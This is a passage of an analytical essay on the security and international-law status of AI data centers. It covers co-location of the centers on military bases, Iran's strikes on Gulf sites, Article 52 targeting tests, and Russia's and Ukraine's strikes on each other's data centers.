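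These are measures of denial, and they would make sense whether or not Washington retaliated. Choosing them suggests that the UAE does not want to rely on the American guarantee alone. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the government's head of cyber security, said in November that data centers must be secured as "sovereign assets" from the first design drawing, according to Gulf News' *Tech leaders call for united approach to power, security, architecture for AI*. He meant Emirati sovereignty, which makes the UAE responsible for protecting them.

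How well denial could work is disputed. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute in Washington reports that 253 of the 5,208 Iranian drones and 150 of the 2,201 ballistic missiles counted by May 6 got through. About 95 percent did not, which he takes as a sign that defending data centers is feasible.

The same figures also suggest that a large drone attack could succeed. If each drone independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker needs 14 for an even chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51), and 45 for a 90 percent chance. Estimates of a Shahed's price run from about $20,000 to $50,000, so 45 would cost roughly $1 million to $2 million. The real number needed would be higher, since some of the drones that got through must have missed their targets, and defences concentrated around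 one campus should do better than a national average. But the building would cost billions, and an attacker could afford a great many drones.

The need for protection also weakens the case for building in the Gulf. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed putting American AI data centers there even before the war, told EnterpriseAM that there were many ways to harden a data center, all of them expensive. Insurance now costs more too. Construction on more than $100 billion of projects has generally continued, and Microsoft announced over $10 billion of Gulf investment in September. Soliman concludes from the continued building that Iran failed to scare the Gulf out of its plans. He may well be right, but the continued building has little bearing on whether American companies make the Gulf safer, because cheap energy, Gulf money and access to customers in Asia and Africa would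 be good reasons to build even if Washington promised nothing.

Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) claims that Abu Dhabi made the campus a target by putting it next to "active launchpads" for American operations. The article, from an Iranian daily, is propaganda that exaggerates how much of the plan the UAE has abandoned, and Iran would like the Gulf states to send the American troops away. But it shows how an opponent can use co-location, since the nearby base gives Iran a ready explanation for an attack and a way to blame the host for it.

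In October Iran renewed the threat to data centers. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said that data centers and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if the war resumed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Later that month the speaker of parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority". He warned governments and funds in the region that they would face "enforcement" if they gave money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. He did not make this threat conditional on the war resuming.

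Rezaei's condition leaves some room for deterrence. If Iran does intend to spare data centers while the fighting is paused, striking one would restart a war it may prefer to avoid, and the threat of American retaliation has regained some force. But the pause has been unreliable. Iran, Israel and the United States exchanged several rounds of missile and drone strikes between the spring and late October, though these were less intense than those of March and April, and the Houthis increased their attacks on Saudi Arabia.

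G42's data center company expected to deliver Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026. Reuters' sources say that this phase will stay at its current site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Once the chips are running, a large AI cluster will be within Iran's range, beside a base full of American troops, and a strike on it will harm the UAE and its American partners far more than a strike on the construction site would have in April.

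## When a data center becomes a lawful target

Iranian state media justified the March attack in Bahrain by claiming that Amazon's site there supported American military operations. If that was true, Iran may have had a legal right to attack the site; otherwise, the attack broke one of the basic rules of war. The first step of the counter-argument, that co-location can make a data center lose its legal protection, relies on the same rules. Under them, what the computers do matters much more than where they are, although their location affects what an enemy will assume they do.

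### The two-part test

Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949, allows states at war to attack only military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and destroying, capturing or disabling it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time (treaty text from the International Criminal Court's Legal Tools database). Every other object is civilian.

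An object can contribute to military action in four ways:

- By its nature, if it is military in itself, like a tank or a missile battery. A server hall rarely is, unless the armed forces built it into something like a command bunker.
- By its location, if the ground it stands on matters to the fighting, like a mountain pass.
- By its purpose, which means its intended future use. A half-built center that the air force has ordered for its own work is an example.
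- By its use, which means what it is doing now. A school becomes a military objective in this way when soldiers move in and fight from it.

Use and purpose usually determine whether a data center is a lawful target, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt. They think the first part of the test is fairly easy to pass. A center that processes military intelligence or runs military AI passes, but one that only stores the personnel files of the US Army's civilian park rangers does not. Lawyers disagree about cases in between. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual accepts indirect contributions, while a study group of the International Law Association wanted a close link between the object and the fighting.

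The second part is harder to pass because the attacker's advantage must be more than speculative. Cloud computing makes this difficult to judge, since operators keep copies of data in several buildings and can move work between them. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one of several copies still gives a definite, though small, advantage. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point and wrote the Lieber Institute's analysis of dual-purpose objects, think it may not give a sufficient advantage. UNIDIR thinks the attacker should assess the advantage as if the backups did not exist. An operator that spreads military work over many sites therefore gives each of them some legal protection if Alcala and Nasu are right, but makes all of them targets if UNIDIR is right.

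Whether a data center is a lawful target also depends on when it is attacked. The 500,000 chips in Amazon's $11 billion data center in Indiana helped to build Claude, which the American military reportedly used against Iran. Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept that the site's status depends on what it is doing when the bomb hits, so having trained the model in the past would not make it a target, but adjusting the model there now for military operations could. A data center may therefore become a military objective for a few months and then stop being one, and an enemy watching from outside would not see the change.

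### Which states the rules bind

Iran, Israel and the United States have never ratified the protocol, but the UAE, Bahrain, China, Russia and most other states have. Its rules formally apply only between states that have accepted them, so they did not govern Iran's strikes in the Gulf and would not govern a war between the United States and China. The same two-part test still applies under customary law, which consists of the rules that states generally follow because they regard them as binding.

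Governments disagree about how to apply the test, and the United States has often preferred an interpretation that gives attackers more freedom. This matters for co-location because a state that attacks an American data center can cite American legal arguments to defend the attack.

Under Article 52, an attacker that is unsure whether an object that normally serves civilians is helping the enemy's forces must presume that it is not. The Pentagon's manual used to deny that customary law contained any such presumption. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes one of the old manual's reasons, that a presumption could "encourage a defender to ignore its obligation to separate" military objectives from civilian ones. A government that put commercial servers beside its bombers and relied on the presumption to protect them would be doing roughly what the Pentagon's lawyers feared.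 In 2023 the Department of Defense changed the manual, which now describes a legal duty to presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

Neither version requires certainty. Klonowska and Schmitt describe doubt as a matter of degree. The attacker weighs how sure it is against the value of the target and the harm if it is wrong. An attacker could therefore accept more doubt about a site that might be directing air strikes than about one that might be storing old maps.

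### Dual-use objects and the American view of the war economy

In *The Dangerous Rise of “Dual-Use” Objects in War* (2025), Hathaway, Khan and Revkin describe several kinds of objects called dual-use. Bridges and airports are designed to serve both soldiers and civilians. An apartment block is civilian until fighters store weapons in it. Banks, bakeries and oil refineries help to feed or finance an army, but civilians need them just as much. A cloud data center can belong in any of these groups, depending on whether it sells computing to anyone, rents one hall to the air force, or merely earns money and pays taxes.

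The argument over banks and refineries is about what American lawyers call war-sustaining objects. The Pentagon's manual allows attacks on some economic targets that pay for an enemy's war, and American aircraft have struck ISIS oil facilities and cash stores on that basis. One legal treatise defends the idea with an example from the American Civil War, when the Union destroyed Confederate cotton because its export paid for weapons.

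Most governments and scholars reject the American view, according to Hathaway and Revkin. So did the expert groups that drafted manuals on war at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. Several NATO members objected when Washington wanted to attack Afghan poppy production, whose profits financed the insurgents. Critics say that the same logic would justify attacking anything that pays tax. Defenders reply that the United States applies the same two-part test as everyone else, and that the second part rules out attacks on income that the enemy can easily replace or that nobody can trace to its military operations.

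On the American view, being on a base makes less difference to whether a data center is a lawful target. AI companies account for a large share of American investment, and an enemy could argue that their income sustains American power wherever their buildings stand. The argument would be weak in a short war, because losing next year's taxes would not affect this month's fighting. It would be harder to answer in a long war, and the United States would be poorly placed to object to an argument based on its own view.

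### Proportionality and precautions

The law limits attacks even on military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker may not launch a strike if it expects the harm to civilians and civilian objects to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. It must also take feasible precautions, such as verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and calling off a strike if the target turns out to be civilian.

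If 5 percent of a data center's servers run targeting software and the rest belong to banks, shops and hospitals, the prevailing view is that the whole building is a military objective. Governments disagree about whether damage to the other 95 percent counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel do not count it, because they regard the building as a single military objective with no civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets the Geneva Conventions, does count it.

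Israel's armed forces make an exception for civilian property inside a building, such as furniture, and count harm to it, according to the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures*. This exception may matter for data centers because many rent space to customers who bring their own machines. A bank could claim that its rack is more like furniture than part of the building. Klonowska and Schmitt doubt that this argument works, since the servers are usually fixed to the building and connected to one another.

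Hathaway and Revkin want governments to count what civilians lose when a shared object is destroyed, including losses that emerge slowly. The American manual leaves out remote harm, such as job losses when a tank factory burns down. But the United States is one of 88 states that by 2025 had endorsed a political declaration promising to consider the foreseeable indirect effects of attacks in populated areas.

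For data centers, these indirect effects are most of the harm, and lawyers have not settled how to count them. Lawyers agree that inconvenience does not count, so a day without food deliveries in Dubai is legally irrelevant. If a hospital lost its records and patients died, those deaths would count if the attacker could have foreseen them, but outsiders rarely know which hospitals use which data center. Lawyers also disagree about whether data is an "object". Amazon has since admitted that some of its Gulf customers' data is permanently lost, and on one view of the law that loss does not count.

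The duty to take precautions might sometimes rule out bombs. Klonowska and Schmitt argue that an attacker that accepts the ICRC's approach would have to use hackers instead, where feasible, if they could cut off the military users and leave everyone else's service running. In Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999, American and NATO forces chose a milder weapon, using carbon fibres to short-circuit power grids without destroying them.

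### Were the Amazon strikes lawful?

The law of armed conflict covered the strikes even if Iran was wrong to attack the UAE and Bahrain, because the same rules apply to the aggressor and the victim. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy. Klonowska and Schmitt point out that an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks. They think Iran more likely struck because the buildings might have been used for military purposes, in which case the legality of the strikes depends on how much doubt Iran had.

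There is no public evidence that any army was using these buildings. Amazon is one of the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers, but an Amazon building is a military objective only if that particular building serves the armed forces. American rules require contractors to store the Pentagon's data in the United States or on Pentagon premises abroad, unless an official authorises an exception. Running AI at the sites is a little more plausible than storing data there, because a nearby data center responds faster and speed matters in combat. Another belligerent's forces might also have used the sites. Klonowska and Schmitt conclude that the strikes were unlawful if the buildings had no military use and no near-certain prospect of one, and that otherwise outsiders lack the information to judge.

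Other scholars take more permissive or more restrictive views. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz of the Asser Institute in The Hague told The Intercept that, under the dominant view, an entire building can qualify as a target once it makes an effective contribution to military action, though he too requires the specific site to be making that contribution at the time. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes and add that even real military use might not have justified them, because a drone cannot hit only the military servers in a shared hall.

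Under that last argument, almost any physical attack on a shared data center would be illegal. This goes beyond the law as most armed forces understand it, since they treat the whole building as the target. Moffet and Travers also suggest that such attacks may break the ban on destroying things civilians need to survive, because water systems now depend on software. But the treaty forbids this only when the attacker's specific purpose is to deny people those necessities, and nobody has shown that this was Iran's aim. Their much stronger and simpler argument is that there is no sign the buildings were doing military work.

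Iran said its claimed missile attack in July was retaliation for American strikes on a nuclear power plant. That justification is legally weaker than the one it gave in March, because the protocol forbids reprisals against civilian objects. But Iran is not a party to the protocol, and the United States has long objected to that rule, so it is uncertain whether customary law forbids such reprisals.

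The same test applies to the United States and Israel. Moffet and Travers report that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. According to SMEX, one of them reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards. Those links would make that building a plausible military objective, but as with Amazon's sites, too little is public to judge the attack itself.

SMEX argues that data centers should not be lawful targets because destroying one currently harms civilians far more than it helps the attacker militarily, though it concedes that this may change. Article 52 does not exempt any type of building, so SMEX's position is better understood as a view of what proportionality will usually require, or as a proposal for a new rule. States have already written one such rule, Article 56, which restricts attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even those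 that are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and kill many civilians. In the meantime, SMEX asks for a firewall between military and civilian uses of data centers, but a tripwire depends on mixing the two.

### How a base affects a data center's legal status

American bases contain schools, chapels and supermarkets. A school does not contribute to military action merely because it is a mile from an air force runway, and neither does a server hall that handles online shopping. For an object's location to count under Article 52, it has to help the military effort in some way, and being on a base does not do that by itself.

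Some scholars come close to saying that being on a military base is enough to make a data center a target. Alcala and Nasu write that a data center's buildings are unlikely to be military objectives because of their location, except at a place that already has military significance, such as a base. Moffet and Travers write that a center may qualify because it is enclosed in a secure military area, but their example is a center placed there to process data close to the fighting, which would qualify anyway because of its work. Klonowska and Schmitt note that views differ on civilian buildings within a larger target such as a military base. An attacker could therefore find some support for treating everything on a base as one target, though the treaty's wording favours the narrower view.

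A data center's location on a base matters mainly as evidence of how it is used. The presumption of civilian status in Article 52 covers objects that normally serve civilians. A data center in a business park clearly does, but an enemy can argue that one on an air base normally does not. American storage rules strengthen this argument abroad, because Pentagon contractors need special authorisation to keep the department's data at any foreign site other than its own premises. A center on an American base in the Gulf is therefore more likely to hold that data than a center across the road.

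Less careful attackers have gone much further on weak evidence. In March 2017, aircraft from the American-led coalition against ISIS bombed a former school near Raqqa, Syria, which the coalition described as a headquarters used only by ISIS. Hathaway and colleagues report that Human Rights Watch found displaced families had been living there and documented at least 40 civilian deaths. The coalition later accepted that figure but still described the building as a militant center. If a democracy with extensive aerial surveillance could make that mistake, other attackers could make it about a windowless data center behind a military checkpoint.

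An enemy that attacks a nearby target, such as a runway, may also hit the data center by accident. The law allows such an attack if the expected damage is not excessive.

### Four kinds of data center on a base

The legal result depends on the tenants, so the table separates four arrangements.

| Work done at the center | Effective contribution to military action? | Definite advantage from an attack? | Probable status |
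|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial only | No, except on the war-sustaining view | No, with the same exception | Civilian object close to military ones |
| Commercial now, with an option for military use | Only if the military use is close to certain | Only if an attack would prevent that use | Civilian at first, but disputed |
| Commercial and military together | Yes | Usually, though less if the work can move elsewhere | Military objective, with civilian harm limiting attacks |
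| Military only | Yes | Usually | Military objective |

The Air Force seems to want purely commercial data centers on its five bases, since it has not committed to using any of the centers. Such a building should keep its civilian status, but its power supply may not. The Army wants the power plants on its own sites to keep the base running when the public grid fails. A plant that does this is a military objective through its use, and a plant contracted to do it may already be a military objective through its purpose. An enemy could lawfully destroy the plant, which would cut power to the server hall next door even if nobody had targeted the hall.

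The option for military use is the hardest to classify. Governments can usually demand the use of private property in an emergency, and American law already lets Washington require companies to put defence orders first. If the mere possibility of military use were enough, every data center in the country would be a target. Klonowska and Schmitt avoid this by requiring that future military use be almost certain. Alcala and Nasu are more permissive and hold that a contract providing for the military use of particular equipment can be enough to show intention. They add that computers with exceptional processing power may qualify as an alternative source of computing for battlefield simulations, even if they are running no military work. AI chips fit that description far better than the servers of an ordinary web host. On this reading, an AI center on a base, with a signed option for military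 use and a secure link to the headquarters, might be a lawful target before it had done any military work.

Fort Bliss and Dugway look likely to mix military and commercial work, since the Army will take part of the computing power as rent. If the Army's share supports operations, any building that holds it becomes a military objective. The developers could limit the effect by putting the Army's machines in a separate building, because each building has to meet the test for a military objective on its own. This would protect the other buildings only while the Army's work stayed out of them. Cloud software moves jobs to whichever machines are free, and an operator that allowed this across the whole campus would give an enemy grounds for attacking all of it.

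A center that does only military work is a lawful target almost anywhere. Moving it onto a base takes away none of its legal protection and gives some protection to civilians who would otherwise be near it. The Army says it prefers campuses for Top Secret work, which would belong in this group.

### Article 58 and the duty to keep civilian objects away

The protocol also places duties on the defender, though *Precautions against the effects of attacks in urban areas* (2017) observes that lawyers write about these much less. Article 58 requires states at war, "to the maximum extent feasible", to try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and to take other necessary precautions. Customary law contains a similar general duty, which the Pentagon's manual recognises.

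Whether co-location is consistent with this depends on whether the computers being moved are a military objective or a civilian object. Moving a nuclear weapons laboratory's computers from a Michigan township to a remote base would take a likely military objective away from houses, as the article requires. If a bank moved its servers from a business park to an air base, however, that would put a civilian object beside military ones, which states are supposed to prevent. Inviting both to the same base would have both effects, and the bank's servers would be in more danger than before if they shared a building with the laboratory's computers.

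Governments can defend the second kind of move in several ways. The article binds the parties to a conflict, and the American leases date from peacetime, although a government can hardly move a billion-dollar campus once a war starts. The article requires only what is feasible, which leaves room for military needs. A supporter of tripwires could also argue that co-location is itself a precaution, because a guarded base is safer than a business park. That might be true against saboteurs in peacetime, but it is probably false in a war with an enemy that can reach the base, since bases are among the first things such an enemy attacks, as Iran did in the Gulf.

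The claim that separation was not feasible is weak when a company had ordinary land available and the armed forces did not need its computing. It is stronger for armed forces that depend on commercial chips. Israel argues that big technology companies give it computing power and storage that it could not obtain from state-owned centers alone. South Korea instead built a separate center for its defence data. When North Korea hacked that center in 2016, civilian data and services were unaffected, according to Klonowska and Schmitt. They suggest that armed forces that have to share buildings should at least avoid buildings that serve hospitals or banks.

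Moffet and Travers go further and say that states have a duty to physically separate military from civilian data centers, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether feasible precautions require that much. Either way, a breach is unlikely to have consequences. The International Criminal Court has no specific offence of failing to take these precautions, and the attacker's duties continue even if the defender neglects its own, so commercial servers on a base remain protected even if the state should not have put them there.

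Defending a data center with weapons creates a similar problem. An anti-aircraft battery beside a server hall is a military objective by nature, so an enemy may lawfully attack it. Article 56 allows dams and nuclear power stations to have defences solely to protect the site, and it forbids attacks on those defences unless they are used for something else, but no such rule covers data centers.

### Tripwires and human shields

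Article 51 of the protocol forbids states from using the presence of civilians to protect military objectives from attack. The ICRC defines the offence as deliberately placing civilians and military objectives together specifically to prevent an attack. A tripwire also places something in an attacker's path to deter an attack, which is similar enough to raise the question of whether it breaks this rule.

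A tripwire differs from a human shield mainly in who provides the protection. A commander who keeps families in a barracks is using civilians to protect soldiers, whereas a government that moves a commercial data center onto a base hopes that the soldiers, and the state behind them, will protect the data center. A tripwire also relies on the attacker's fear of retaliation rather than its reluctance to kill civilians. Posting soldiers beside a server hall is not shielding, because soldiers are not civilians.

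The ban also concerns people, so filling a base with civilian servers would not break it as long as hardly anyone worked there. But the servers could still serve as a shield if, for example, a government ran its targeting software on machines that also kept a country's hospitals working, expecting this to make the enemy hesitate. Moffet and Travers ask whether armed forces that share commercial clouds are using the population as a "digital shield". Most armed forces probably share them because commercial computing is good and cheap, and sharing is shielding in the legal sense only if the aim is to prevent an attack. A government that advertised co-location as a deterrent would have stated that aim in public, and it would need to show that it was relying on its own retaliation and not on the harm to patients.

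Under a revision of the Pentagon's war manual, a party that uses human shields is responsible for injuries to them, but an attacker may share that responsibility (*US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

The law of proportionality also requires an attacker to count expected civilian deaths as incidental harm, but not the deaths of soldiers serving as a tripwire. Those soldiers' deaths are supposed to force their government to respond. Replacing civilian guards with soldiers at a military data center would therefore make an attack on it both more provocative and easier to justify legally.

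### Lawful targets and likely targets

The law determines whether a state at war may attack a data center, but whether it wants to depends on the target's military value. A server on a base that sends out orders for spare parts may be a lawful target, but an enemy with 50 long-range missiles will not use one on it. A commercial campus in Texas that is training the world's most capable model, with no military customer, is a civilian object on most readings of the law. Yet it is the first thing a rival would attack if it reasoned as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict.

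The precautions required by Article 57 do affect priority, because an attacker that can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If an air force ran the same software in a city and on a desert base, an enemy that followed the law would have to choose the base over the city site. This would protect people in the city but increase the risk to any commercial tenant on the base.

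The military-objective test also applies only within a war. Starting a war is a separate wrong under the United Nations Charter, whatever the target, unless the attacker is acting in self-defence. The International Court of Justice considered a self-defence claim in its 2003 ruling on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988. The United States argued that Iran had used the platforms for military purposes. The court was not satisfied that the attacks had been necessary, and it noted a lack of evidence that the United States had complained to Iran about military activity on the platforms. Proof that a data center did military work would therefore help a state justify striking it in peacetime, but would not be enough on its own.

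For this reason, the earlier model probably overstated one effect of co-location. In that model, moving a center onto a base halved the attacker's political and legal penalty, from 20 to 10. In peacetime, most of that penalty comes from starting a war, so it should stay close to 20. The tripwire is then easier to defend, and the result depends mainly on whether the move makes the center a more valuable target.

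Suppose the site abroad is worth 100 to an attacker if it does only commercial work and 120 if it also does military work. The attacker cannot see inside and assigns probability q to military work there. With the other invented figures unchanged (s = 0.8, p = 0.7, R = 100), the expected gain is 0.8 × (100 + 20q) and the expected cost is 90, so the strike is worthwhile only if q is above 0.625. A commercial center on a base could therefore be safe from a peacetime strike if the attacker thought the chance of military work there was 50% or less.

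The government could lower q by naming the customers, letting outsiders inspect the building and banning its own forces from using it. Each step would also give the attacker reason to see the center as just a company's property, which might lower p, the chance of retaliation that the base was supposed to raise. If p fell from 0.7 to 0.6, a strike would break even even if the attacker were certain that no military work went on inside.

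Legal risk also differs between attackers. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power grid, which it could do because Ukraine had accepted its jurisdiction. Iran, the UAE and Bahrain are not members, so the officers who ordered the Amazon strikes have little reason to fear the court. Even a government that expects no trial may want allies, customers or neutral states to accept its explanation for a strike, and a military base visible near the data center in satellite photographs is useful for that, whether or not it has any legal weight.

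## Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers: civilian siting without protection

In September and October 2026, Russia and Ukraine attacked more than a dozen of each other's commercial data centers, and no report places any of these on a military base. This counts against the view that data centers become targets because they share sites with the military. Separation may still make attacks less likely, but these reports can't settle that, because data centers that were not attacked would not have made the news.

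### The sequence of attacks

Russia and Ukraine were already attacking each other's economies. On September 1 President Putin said he had ordered massive strikes on Ukraine's energy system in response to Ukrainian attacks on Russian refineries, according to IntelliNews' *Putin orders massive strikes on Ukraine's energy grid*. Since the middle of the summer, Ukraine had been using drones to attack the warehouses of Wildberries, Russia's biggest online retailer, and then those of its rival Ozon.

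Russia struck data centers first. On September 18, *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), from the state outlet Sputnik, described an overnight attack on De Novo, a data center in Kyiv. Five days later, drones twice hit a Kyiv convention center that housed the Parkovy data center, and on October 1 Parkovy announced that it was shutting down completely, according to EMPR's *Sberbank Data Center Attack Disrupts Services*. An attack that day also disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*.

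Ukraine answered on October 8 with a drone attack on the largest data center of Yandex, the technology company often called Russia's Google. By October 11 it had hit two more Yandex sites, leaving two of the company's five data centers working. It next attacked a site in Balakovo, on the Volga, belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and Yandex's main rival in AI, and then one belonging to the social media company VK.

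| Date (2026) | Site | Attacker | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 18 and 30 | De Novo, Kyiv | Russia | Damage not reported |
| September 23 | Parkovy, Kyiv | Russia | Closed |
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Ukraine | Fire; all operations halted |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga region | Ukraine | Several modules disabled |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Ukraine | All operations halted |
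| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | Ukraine | Bank reported no disruption, but users did |
| October 18 | VK, Leningrad region | Ukraine | Company reported no disruption, but users did |

### The damage

The attacks on Yandex disrupted email, maps, banking, taxis and food delivery, as well as government agencies that used its servers. By November 10 the company had restored about 97 percent of the affected cloud data and said the rest was permanently lost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026). Customers who had switched on automatic backups lost nothing. Yandex also withdrew its financial forecast for the year. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) estimated that rebuilding would take up to six months if there were no more drone attacks.

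The struck sites housed all three supercomputers on which Yandex trained its AI models. These run on A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020 and which sanctions make hard for Russia to replace. Early commentators therefore expected a serious loss. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on October 16 that the strikes would probably set Russian AI back further. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, told The Kyiv Independent that the setback would be significant.

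Ten days after Martin's article, Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed and that it had moved them to more secure locations (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). The company has an interest in saying so, and O'Brien, in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, accuses Russia of playing down the attacks. But Yandex has admitted other losses, including its customers' data, which makes its statement somewhat credible. Even by its own account, the machines were still offline 18 days after the first strike. Yandex could move them because they were fairly small by current standards. Nobody could move a campus of 500,000 chips in a few weeks.

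The strikes on Yandex and Sberbank data centers do not seem to have hurt anyone inside the buildings. Yandex reported no injuries at Kaluga, Sberbank reported none at Balakovo, and Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports none at Sasovo. Ukraine therefore put very large data centers out of action without causing the deaths that a tripwire relies on.

### What each side said

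Russia's defence ministry claimed that each of its targets had a military use. It said Ukrainian forces used a data center belonging to the bank Ukrsibbank to "collect, process, and store intelligence information", according to Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Kiev Data Center and Black Sea Supply Routes* (2026). It made similar claims about De Novo and about centers run by the telecoms companies Vodafone and Datagroup. The Hungarian site Infostart's *Az oroszok megpróbálják ledarálni az ukránok adatközpontjait, ezzel elvágva a kommunikációt* (2026) reports a more specific claim, that a Cosmonova center helped operate the Starlink satellite links the Ukrainian army uses. Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that the purpose of the strikes was to disrupt the flow of information and destabilise daily life.

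The ministry gave no evidence for its statements, but some of them are plausible, since a telecoms company carries soldiers' traffic along with everyone else's. However, that argument would apply to nearly every large network operator in a country at war, and it doesn't show how much the army would lose if one building burned.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gave a different kind of reason. Asked about Sasovo, he told reporters, "We always respond in kind", and said the Russians "have been and still are striking our data centers", according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine war latest*. He did not mention any military work at Yandex. Fakti.bg's *Data Center Strikes*, a translated Politico article, says the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications. But it also quotes a senior official familiar with the operation, who said the Ukrainians wanted to show that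 "both sides can play in this game".

Joseph Jarnacki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Politico that the attacks probably broke the law of war. Zelensky had also suggested that the strikes made social networks less "toxic", after users noticed fewer pro-Russian bots. Legal scholar Kubo Mačák says in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia* that hosting bots would not be enough to make a data center a lawful target. Independent researchers found no evidence that the strikes had disrupted Russian disinformation.

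### Did the sites serve armed forces?

Reporters have not established that any of the three Yandex sites did military work. Bendett says Russia's military AI programmes have traditionally run separately from commercial developers but depend on some of the same computing resources, chips and specialists. Russia had also just announced plans to share data from drone attacks with developers to train their models. These links are between the army and the industry as a whole, so they don't show what was running at Sasovo or Vladimir in October.

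Sasovo is a poor example of civilian siting for another reason. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* reports that the data center stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool plant that supplies the defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. It was unclear at first whether the drones were aimed at the plant, the servers or both. Zelensky's answer and the two further attacks on Yandex within three days suggest that Ukraine was targeting the servers. If it was also targeting the plant, Sasovo partly supports the counter-argument, because Yandex had put its largest data center beside a military target. Kaluga and Vladimir are better examples of separation from military targets.

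The Sberbank site is close to a hydroelectric plant and to the Balakovo nuclear power plant, which supplies its electricity. Daily Sabah's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* says that neither plant reported damage. A stray drone could have caused an international scandal, but that risk did not deter Ukraine. The case is only loosely comparable to a tripwire, which deters through the risk of war rather than the risk of a nuclear accident.

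### Military use, economic harm and retaliation in kind

An attacker that wants to disrupt military use would probably choose data centers that work for the army, while one that wants to do economic harm would probably choose those that the most customers depend on. An attacker retaliating in kind would hit the same kind of target the enemy hit, and only after the enemy had struck first.

Military use of the data centers is the weakest explanation for Ukraine's choices. Ukrainian leaders did not claim it in public. If they had evidence, they had good reason to say so, because it would have answered the legal criticism. They may have kept quiet to protect intelligence sources, and Zelensky did say he couldn't share all the details.

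An economic motive fits the choice of Yandex much better. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes a campaign to undermine the Russian economy by hitting infrastructure vital to some of its largest businesses. Ukrainian officials had been open about this aim when they struck Wildberries warehouses. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser in Zelensky's office, told DW that interrupting military supplies was only one reason for those attacks, and that the damage would also reach the company's creditors, including two state-owned banks. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, sees Russia's own strikes as part of a similar campaign to damage Ukraine's economy and make civilian life harder.

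Economic harm explains the Balakovo strike less well, because most of that complex was unfinished. Russia's biggest supercomputer, however, is due to start work there in 2027. Daily Sabah inferred that the attacks were aimed at Russia's AI ambitions. If so, a data center can become a target because of what it may later compute, even with no soldiers nearby and few customers yet.

Retaliation best explains the timing. Ukraine had attacked Russian businesses for months but did not strike data centers until about three weeks after Russia's attack on De Novo. A Russian pro-war blogger who writes as Art Jockey said both countries had treated data centers as an informal red line, and that Putin's decision to cross it removed the restraint on Ukraine. However, Microsoft reported in 2022 that a Russian cruise missile had hit a Ukrainian government data center early in the invasion, so the line was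 never absolute. Ukraine had also already expanded its campaign from refineries to warehouses, and might have attacked data centers eventually without provocation.

If there was a red line, it worked as deterrence by punishment, with each country's data centers protected by the threat of retaliation against the other's. Russia gave up that protection even though it had more to lose and Ukraine had both the means to retaliate and a record of doing so. Serhiy Petrenko, who used to run Yandex's Ukrainian branch, estimates that 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in Moscow and the surrounding region, within range of Ukrainian drones, while Ukraine's networks are more dispersed. "The Russians, I think, didn't think it would get that far, that fast", Bendett said.

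The retaliation also did not end the Russian strikes. Moscow reported hitting the Ukrsibbank center on October 10, two days after Sasovo, and Sputnik's *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026) counts six strikes on five centers in all of October. Russia had already claimed six centers by September 29, so the pace may have slowed. But several of October's targets were in Odesa and Mykolaiv, so Russia may also have been running out of large targets in Kyiv.

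A data center's location has almost no effect on its risk of retaliation in kind. If the United States bombed a rival's data centers, American data centers would be the natural target in return, whether or not they were on military bases.

### What the hits say about the sites that escaped

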